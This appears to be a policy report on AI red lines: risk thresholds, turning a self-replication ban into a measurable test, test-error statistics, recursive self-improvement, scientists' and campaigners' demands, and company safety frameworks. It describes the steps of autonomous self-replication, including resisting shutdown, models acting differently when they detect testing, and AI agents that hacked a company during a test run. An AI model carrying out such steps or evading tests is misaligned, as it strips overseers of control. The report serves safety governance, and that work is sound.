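The report's central advice is to leave a margin of safety. It distinguishes increases in risk that are merely detectable from those that are substantial or severe, and would generally place the threshold at "substantial". A threshold at "detectable" would punish developers for testing carefully, since a sensitive test can find very small effects, while one at "severe" would leave no room for error. The report also opposes letting companies alone set the thresholds, and would make developers prove that their models fall below them.

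The table gives some of the recommended thresholds, with a question that each leaves for testers.

| Danger | Recommended threshold | Question for testers |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Model is substantially more useful for malicious work than the internet, scientific literature and manuals | How much is substantial? |
| Cyberattacks | Model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks | Which attacks are novel? |
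| Autonomy | Model can copy itself, or carry out open-ended research at critical steps in improving models | Which steps are critical? |
| Illegal content | Model complies with requests for illegal toxic content | Under which country's law? |
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds industry standards and causes substantially unequal outcomes | By which measure of fairness? |
| Economic disruption | Systems can displace many jobs without adequate relief, leaving large groups with no means to subsist | Did AI cause the losses? |

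The last two thresholds depend on outcomes, so tests before release cannot show whether they will be crossed. Of the dangers in the table, CBRN weapons have the most detailed numbers. These come from uplift studies, in which some participants plan a fictitious attack using only the internet and others also use the model. Experts then grade the plans. The report treats a rise of 25 percentage points in the estimated chance of success as intolerable. If the internet-only group's estimated chance is 10 percent, the threshold for the group with the model is 35 percent.

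This measure works badly when success is rare. A model that raised a novice's chance from 1 percent to 20 percent would make success twenty times as likely and still pass. The report offers another measure for studies that compare novices with experts. Under it, a model fails if it closes at least half the gap between novice and expert performance and adds at least 10 percentage points. If experts succeed 30 percent of the time, the same model fails. A rule would have to specify in advance which measure applies.

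### From a phrase to a test

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists self-replication "without explicit human authorization" among its examples. A ban on autonomous self-replication worded this way is easy to support, but an inspector could not yet apply it.

The wording of a red line can determine whether it bans a capability or an event. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a 2024 scientists' statement that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the same statement without the words "be able to". Those words make the statement forbid a capability, which testers can look for. If they are left out, a model that could copy itself complies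 until it does so.

A red line against autonomous replication must first define replication. "Copying" is too broad, because companies routinely run many copies of a model to serve their customers. Under a better definition, a system replicates itself when it starts a working copy of its own model, or of another with similar abilities, on equipment that it has chosen. Similar models are included so that a system can't avoid the definition by training and running a near-identical model. The replication is autonomous if nobody asked for that copy, even if somebody assigned the task that led to it.

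The rule also needs to define authorisation. It could require a named person to approve each copy in advance, including where it will run, so that general permission to "do whatever the task requires" would not count. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. The rule might therefore also require that person to be able to explain what the copy is for.

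The red line then needs an indicator that testers can measure. Self-replication involves roughly five steps: the system gets access to its own model files, obtains computing power, moves the files there, starts the copy, and keeps it running when someone tries to shut it down. Testers can record how often a model completes each step and how often it completes all five.

The test would run on an isolated network with imitation cloud accounts and payment services. Raman and colleagues advise giving testers a version of the model that they do not have to trick into cooperating, because attackers can get around virtually all current safeguards. Testers also need to make enough attempts. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts would still fail 30 times in a row about 4 percent of the time. To rule out a success rate of 1 percent with similar confidence, testers need about 300 attempts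 without a success.

The threshold should be set below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Raman and colleagues would set the self-replication threshold "several levels prior" to the act. They also suggest that evaluators could compare the threshold with the upper end of the uncertainty range instead of the average result, so that a model does not pass just because the test was small or noisy.

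Finally, the rule has to name who decides and what follows. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held thought that developers should supply at least a baseline assessment and that outsiders should be able to challenge it. They also warned against letting one organisation both sell services to a developer and audit it. With illustrative numbers, the result might be:

> No developer may release a model that can replicate itself without human authorisation. Evaluators appointed by the regulator shall test each frontier model, with its safeguards removed, in at least 300 attempts. The developer shall halt work on the model if the model completes any three of the five steps in half of the attempts, or if the evaluators cannot rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that its success rate for all five exceeds 1 percent. Work may resume only after the regulator approves a new assessment.

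Governments could still argue about the numbers, but once they agreed on them, two teams of evaluators should usually reach the same verdict. The rule has gaps. For example, a model that always completes two steps but never a third would pass.

### Why test error matters

Suppose a test has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous model, and developers submit twenty such models. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent. A 10 percent error rate is far too high where a single failure could be irreversible.

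Even if the test missed only 1 percent of dangerous models, there would still be an 18 percent chance that at least one passed. To cut that chance to 5 percent, the test could miss only about one dangerous model in 400. A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent tests each miss 10 percent of dangerous models, only 1 percent will get past both.

The errors may not be independent. If every developer uses the same flawed test, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes could be as low as 10 percent, but if one passes, all twenty might. Models may also behave differently when tested, so Raman and colleagues would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it can distinguish evaluation from deployment at least 60 percent of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned.

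A stricter test catches more of the dangerous models but also stops more of the harmless ones. If it wrongly fails 10 percent of 200 harmless models, developers will have to halt work on 20 of them needlessly. Scientists can estimate both error rates, but deciding how much of each error to accept is a political choice.

### What risk modelling cannot yet supply

Ideally, regulators would set a threshold by working out how a capability leads to harm. Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts, who discussed two ways to do this, neither of which is ready for routine use. One breaks an attack into steps and estimates the probability and damage at each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects whose probabilities change as evidence arrives, to estimate whether a threat has crossed a threshold.

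The hardest problem is validating these models, because the AI catastrophes they describe have not happened and the aim is to prevent them. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against records of past floods. Researchers can check parts of an AI risk model, for example by comparing its assumptions with uplift studies, and can test whether small changes to uncertain inputs alter its conclusion. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but a stable model may still be wrong.

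Another problem is that researchers can model only a few of the ways an AI system might cause harm, so their estimates of total risk may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help to compare safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release. Adding detail doesn't always help, because when data is sparse it can make an estimate seem more accurate than it is.

Most models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one stage of a cyberattack is likely to be good at the others. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If attackers who succeed at the first step always succeed at the rest, it succeeds 50 percent of the time. To account for this kind of dependence in a model with ten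 inputs, someone would have to estimate the relationship between the inputs in each of 45 pairs.

Expert judgement is important because data are scarce, but few people understand both AI and, say, pathogens. Some researchers use AI models to simulate experts, which is cheap but circular, since the systems being assessed would help produce the assessment. Participants did not settle how often to update risk models, though they generally preferred to update them in response to new evidence and not only on a fixed schedule.

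The paper makes six recommendations, mostly about institutions: independent evaluators, disclosure of assumptions, different levels of access for different audiences, legal protection for people who report risks in good faith, shared incident reporting, and the use of several risk models at once. Similar results from different models would increase confidence in a result. But a risk threshold depends on the total damage, and two models can give very different estimates of that total even when both show the same safeguard working best.

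### The hard case: recursive self-improvement

Self-replication has a recognisable end point, which is a second working copy. Recursive self-improvement has no such point, because AI can suggest a line of code, run an experiment, design the next one or manage a whole research programme, and people can withdraw from each activity gradually.

Leading companies have already automated part of their AI research and development. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI model Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) cites an OpenAI employee as saying that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, although people still direct the experiments.

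Whether AI participation in research breaches a red line on recursive improvement depends on how the term is defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that greater participation does not by itself show recursive improvement, because each round of improvements must also increase the capacity for the next. For the more autonomous version of recursive improvement, the paper calls for definitions that specify how much people are still involved, and where.

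*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a mathematical boundary based on a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the one used for epidemics. Suppose a 10 percent gain in research productivity produces better AI, which brings a further gain of 8 percent, then 6.4 percent, and so on. Each gain is 0.8 times the last, so the process fades after adding about 50 percent in total. If each gain were 1.1 times the last, the process would accelerate. The crossover depends on whether AI's contribution outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, and does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

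This definition is precise, but the number is hard to measure. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November 2026 report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders could not check the estimate properly.

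Full automation of research would be an easier line to recognise, but it may come too late. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also thought a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

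Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about this problem in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided over red lines. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check, for instance, but a model could reach it without causing an intelligence explosion, or cause one without reaching it. Another feared that a red line would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. Several preferred mandatory reporting. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how many researchers hold each view.

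One response is to draw several lines. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), a 2026 Chinese commentary from Huxiu, proposes five levels. Ordinary research assistance would face no extra limits, and systems that optimise towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. Systems that propose their own hypotheses would need outside testing, and those that do most of the research would need a licence and continuous audits. The highest level, complete recursive self-improvement, would be prohibited without supervision. This suits a gradual process better than a single line, but regulators would still have to decide whether to measure "most of the research" by tasks, hours or importance.

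Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring human understanding instead. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors select a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. This gives "human control" a test with a recognisable failure. But the audits don't measure how fast AI is improving, and a team could fully understand research that was still dangerous. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that there are also not yet clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

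### Short rules or exact ones?

L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants a short list of rules that everyone can remember. His essay *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) suggests rules such as "Do not deceive" and "Do not evade human oversight". He argues that companies' long policies are hard for the public to follow, which makes violations hard to spot and gives lawyers room to negotiate. He thinks a short list would let ordinary citizens object when an AI system breaks a rule. Reif accepts that the list could not replace detailed regulation and technical work, but thinks society needs the basic prohibitions first.

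*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also starts from a general principle, but argues that nobody can mechanically determine whether an AI system has caused "harm" or evaded "human control". For an AI agent in a business, it suggests sub-rules that an inspector can check, such as not sending money to outside accounts without explicit authorisation and not deleting audit logs.

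Exact rules, by contrast, can miss cases they do not name. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) points out that a ban on specific dangerous outputs has to anticipate every topic, phrasing and context. Developers add each new prohibition after someone has found the gap. Similarly, the 1899 ban on gas-filled projectiles did not cover canisters.

A short rule can be clear, as "No gas" was. "Do not deceive" is just as short, but it leaves unclear whether an AI system may bluff at poker or help to plan a surprise party. Reif would leave behaviour that is wrong only in some circumstances to a human supervisor, but deception is itself an example of such behaviour.

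A sensible compromise is to put the general prohibition in the main text and the tests in an annex that experts can update. Experts could then change the number of attempts, the five steps and the pass mark without changing the ban on unauthorised self-replication. A developer whose model passed every test but then copied itself without authorisation would still have broken the rule. For this to work, someone needs the authority to declare a breach that the tests missed, and states and companies may be reluctant to grant it.

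### Moving the line

Experts who can tighten a threshold can also loosen it, and critics of red lines expect developers and governments to loosen thresholds as models approach them. Changing a threshold is not always a sign of bad faith. US officials relaxed the rules that followed Asilomar. One researcher told Field and colleagues that a threshold set today might look "pretty silly" once models had crossed it without much consequence.

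A red line can also shift without anyone rewriting it if it is measured against existing models. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be at most 5 percentage points more helpful to an attacker than the models already available. After five releases, attackers could have gained 25 points without any developer breaking the rule. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and reject existing models as the only baseline. A fixed baseline avoids the problem. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, used the information available on the web in about 2023 as its baseline.

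Drafters can also make it harder to change a threshold deliberately. They could require published evidence for any relaxation, give the decision to someone other than the developer, and apply the new threshold only to models that have not yet begun testing. A government determined to let a model through could still override these conditions, but it would have to do so openly.

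## What have scientists and campaigners asked for?

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western computer scientists published one of the earliest lists of red lines for advanced AI. Campaigners later asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Both groups have had more success spreading the idea of red lines than getting specific ones adopted.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

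The list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior scientists from China and the West write joint statements. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in October 2023. IDAIS has held five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). At the first, Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before they trained or deployed a system. Russell said a developer who could not do so should not build one, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

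The Beijing meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has five red lines:

- No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- No AI system should act to "unduly" increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
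- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The other lines depend on the fifth, because testers cannot find a dangerous ability that a model successfully hides. Words such as "unduly" and "serious" would need definitions before anyone could apply them. The scientists wanted researchers to develop tests for each line before models came close to crossing it, and they put the burden of proof on developers.

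They also proposed a way to enforce the red lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Access to global markets would depend on a country's rules passing an international audit, so developers would gain little by moving to a country with looser rules. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

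Participants at the Venice meeting in September 2024 called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that safety work in one country also protects the others. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, introduces the meeting by recalling the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to confront the danger of nuclear weapons together. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its participants asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

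The latest meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The full statement appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting. The statement relies on thresholds more than on outright bans. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and its release delayed, though not necessarily permanently. They would put these levels in "a legal compact" instead of relying on promises alone. For biology, the scientists proposed tiers of oversight like the safety levels used for laboratories.

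The London statement also suggests that models had reached or come close to two of the Beijing lines within about two years. It reports that some frontier systems could execute attacks that once took specialists weeks, and that controlled studies had found "substantial virology uplift" in writing laboratory protocols. Whether either finding breaches a line depends on how one reads "serious" and "substantially", and the Beijing statement did not appoint anyone to decide.

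### Red lines as unfinished research

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a conference in Singapore in May 2026. They included government officials and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, all acting in a personal capacity. Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe it as an agreement on research priorities and "not a policy document", so it imposes no red lines. They write that carefully defined risk thresholds can serve as "early warnings or red lines", for example when a model can substantially assist cyberattacks.

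One of the priorities for loss of control is "defining clear, operationalizable red lines", so two years after Beijing, many of the scientists most concerned about the problem still considered the red lines unfinished. Casper and Mindermann also report that AI behaviour that undermines human control has become a major obstacle to safety testing, which is close to what the fifth Beijing line was meant to prevent. They argue that competitors could share thresholds with little disadvantage to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

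The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and 29 governments back, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* say that the 2026 edition recognised red lines as an emerging concept in governance, but recognising them is not endorsing them. According to the law firm Wiggin, the report says AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too late if they wait for strong evidence but may adopt rules that don't work if they act early. A red line tied to a capability is one way to handle this, because governments can agree on it in advance and it restricts nobody until a model comes near that capability.

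### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at a high-level UN meeting on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The first signatories included more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations, according to *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). The campaign's website now lists over 300 people and over 90 organisations.

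The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and former presidents of Ireland and Colombia. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers' plan for meeting that deadline went only as far as starting treaty talks. By then, they hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to launch them.

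As of early December 2026, governments had not met the demand. In September a group led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but campaigners were still asking them that week to open negotiations on thresholds. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and companies meeting in Paris on 9 November pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Such pledges could help enforce a red line, but they do not specify what is forbidden.

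The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives ten examples of possible red lines. Six concern how people use AI: nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonating humans, endangering children, and manipulating large populations. The other four concern the systems themselves: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can immediately shut down once people lose control.

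The campaign endorses none of these examples. Its organisers say scientists and diplomats will have to define the lines together, and they want specialists to draft proposals in their own fields. In March 2026, for instance, the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention began listing ways to misuse AI. Leaving the lines undefined also makes it easier to gather signatures, because someone worried mainly about surveillance and someone worried about rogue AI can both sign, though they may disagree about which prohibition should come first.

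The six dangers that came up at every workshop (CBRN uplift, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children) are similarly broad. People who agree that cyberattacks belong on the list can still disagree about what to prohibit. The Beijing scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out a seriously harmful cyberattack by itself. The campaign's example forbids only the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, so a company could still build one if it kept it contained.

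### The demand to limit recursive self-improvement

A year after the launch, campaigners made a more specific request. On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which holds AI safety meetings alongside diplomatic events, published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026). It calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely", on the grounds that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond.

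Companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. The statement asks governments to base a common threshold on those limits, which independent experts would verify, though it does not propose a number. An independent authority would make developers show that their models are safe, even those used only internally, which matters because companies can automate their research without releasing anything. Auditors would choose what to test and publish what they found. Governments would also make emergency plans, including ways to shut systems down.

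By 28 September, when the statement was four days old, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it. That is far fewer than signed the Global Call, perhaps because the statement was so new or because a specific demand attracts less support.

Other groups have made demands about the same danger. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome in July 2026 opposed full automation only if people lack the means to monitor and halt it. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants development to stop. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) also asks for licences, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national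 markets.

Senior people at the AI companies have asked for less. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement whose signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Clark reproduces it, the statement says society may need the option to buy time. Using that option would be a separate decision.

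| Who asked | What they want on self-improvement | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | No AI system able to improve itself without human approval and assistance | Improvement that people approve and take part in |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (example only) | No AI system able to improve itself significantly without human authorisation | Authorised or minor improvement |
| Rome meeting (Arms Control Association) | No full automation without the means to monitor and halt it | Automation that people can monitor and halt |
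| AI Safety Connect and partners | A limit until it is safe, with a verified common threshold | Work below the threshold |
| Aguirre | A halt to development | AI research that is not recursive self-improvement |
| Company scientists (Clark) | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Everything, until someone decides to use the tools |

These demands are less compatible than they look. A company whose AI systems did nearly all of its research but had a working off switch might satisfy the Rome participants, but not Aguirre.

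### The demand to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute had already gone further in October 2025, when it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human performance in essentially every cognitive domain. You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes lifting the prohibition conditional on broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely and on strong public support. Because the prohibition could end, it is closer to a moratorium than to a red line in the strict sense.

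The main advantage of a ban on superintelligence over a list of red lines is that it would cover dangers the list might omit, which a system that surpassed people at everything might pose. But, like recursive self-improvement, superintelligence could arrive gradually, with no obvious point at which to stop. The ban would also deny people the benefits of such a system, so governments are less likely to accept it than a ban on helping terrorists.

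Support for limits on AI now extends well beyond computer science. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, and its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Campaigners have also begun to target individual companies, as the Future of Life Institute did in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

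### Do governments listen?

The clearest borrowing is by campaigners from scientists. The Global Call's example on self-replication credits Chinese and American scientists and closely follows the Beijing wording, with two changes. The campaign's version covers only "significant" self-improvement, and it requires human authorisation but not human assistance. A system that could rewrite itself without human help after a manager approved would therefore cross the Beijing line but not the campaign's.

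The influence of such calls on official texts is harder to establish. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, the head of Beijing-based Concordia AI called for consensus on red lines, which he described as risks that may be "intolerable" to the international community. Companies there promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". The wording is similar, but the speech and the pledge came from the same summit, so one need not have led to the other.

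According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres devoted part of a 2026 speech to "red lines". The same year, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", which the Beijing scientists had warned of in 2024. However, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) traces China's willingness to discuss global AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first IDAIS meeting.

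Accidents may have persuaded governments more than statements did. The September declaration, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers near its beginning to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test run had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scientists' years of warnings about such events probably helped officials interpret them, but few governments acted on the warnings until one occurred.

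Sometimes the scientists and the officials are the same people. A Singaporean government agency helped to run the Singapore Consensus, and staff from British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes contributed to it. This gives scientists a direct route into government, but it also means that a shared phrase is weak evidence that one side persuaded the other. In all these cases, the official texts share mostly vocabulary with the scientists' texts, and no government adopted a specific prohibition together with a test for it.

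Chinese participation may even be a disadvantage in Washington. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* quotes the Trump administration's complaint that too many international efforts promote burdensome regulation or "have been influenced by Chinese companies". The Global Call's organisers list Vice President Vance among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, but in September 2026 President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

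### Who is speaking, and for whom?

The dialogues were designed around China and the West, and most other countries, whose priorities may differ, have had little part in them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in a UN consultation with over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments that want computers and trained engineers may see red lines as a concern of rich countries.

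The campaigners can reply that they have involved a wider range of countries. Representatives from Brazil and India attended the Global Call's workshops, and its signatories include groups from Bangladesh, Nepal and the Gambia. A country with no prospect of building the most dangerous systems would also give up little if they were banned, and an engineered pandemic would reach it anyway. This is a reasonable argument for including red lines in a wider agreement, but it does not justify leaving out capacity-building.

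A second objection is that the apparent consensus comes from a small circle. All four founders of IDAIS signed the Global Call and sit on the Singapore Consensus steering committee. Communications of the ACM reports that two co-founders of The Future Society started AI Safety Connect. The statements are therefore not independent. The workshops have a similar problem, because people who attend a meeting about red lines probably already favour them and may have read the campaign's examples beforehand.

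The best reply is that people with different interests have produced overlapping lists. The Singapore Consensus, with contributors from competing American and Chinese companies, prioritizes four of the six workshop dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child abuse material and loss of control. It has no separate category for autonomous weapons or mass manipulation, so there is better evidence of agreement on the four than on all six. A stronger test would be to ask randomly chosen experts to write their own lists before seeing anyone else's.

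Some experts doubt the more extreme risks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed fears that AI will take over. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, and that societies should focus on becoming more resilient. Few sceptics sign calls for red lines, so a long list of signatories does not show how experts as a whole are divided.

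Supporters of red lines can answer that banning a capability does little harm if the capability never arrives. This argument holds for self-replication, where a harmless model should pass the tests, but not for a general halt, which would do harm whether or not the danger was real. The sceptics' position is weaker on cyberattacks than on loss of control, since AI-assisted attacks are already happening. The two sides have moved closer on resilience, which the 2026 Singapore Consensus made one of four main research areas.

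Other critics think the Global Call does not go far enough. In a discussion of *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, one reader was disappointed that the call never mentions human extinction. Another replied that extinction might be too vague for such a document, and that the gradual loss of control described in the call is a more likely route to disaster.

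## What limits have AI companies set themselves, and have they kept them?

Most leading Western AI developers have published limits on their models. They have sometimes held back a model or refused a customer even though this hurt them. But they have also weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe.

### The Seoul promise

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

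Each framework was supposed to name thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. The company would explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and consult outsiders such as its home government. It would monitor how close its models were to the thresholds. It would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

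That last promise does not depend on what competitors do. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and can change its approach if it publicly explains why. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but they did not appoint anyone to make that assessment. The Seoul text is therefore low on all three of Abbott and colleagues' measures, which are obligation, precision and delegation.

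### From test to halt

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes a basic sequence that frontier safety frameworks share. The developer tests a model during training and before and after release, and tries to draw out everything the model can do. If the model reaches a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards against misuse and theft. If those safeguards are insufficient, the developer halts deployment or development.

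Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. The first covers helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers replacing the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The third concerns AI systems that could sabotage the institutions relying on them, including Anthropic. The fourth concerns automated research.

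For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards, which include software that screens for dangerous requests and answers, and rewards for people who find ways around it. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

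Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the speed, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

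Crossing the research threshold does not automatically halt anything. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development, test its models for signs of misaligned goals, and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the benefits justify the risks. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate body of trustees must also approve.

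Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks its models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership can overrule it.

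The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal body reviews it. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not tell which body could stop a release without the agreement of the company's executives.

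### The example of cyberattack

These frameworks would treat the same hacking ability differently. The table compares them, using the dates shown.

| Developer | Threshold for cyberattack | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Critical: finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
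| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | Stronger security, and a safety case before release |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None | No cyberattack safeguard required by this policy |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek (June 2026) | No published framework | The companies defer to Chinese regulation |

Suppose a model can break into an ordinary company's network by itself but not into a well-defended power grid. OpenAI would probably rate it "high". Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm attackers could do with it. Anthropic's policy would not treat the hacking ability as a threshold, though its separate usage policy restricts cyber misuse. Even the companies most willing to write thresholds therefore have no common test for dangerous hacking ability, which the Beijing scientists proposed banning.

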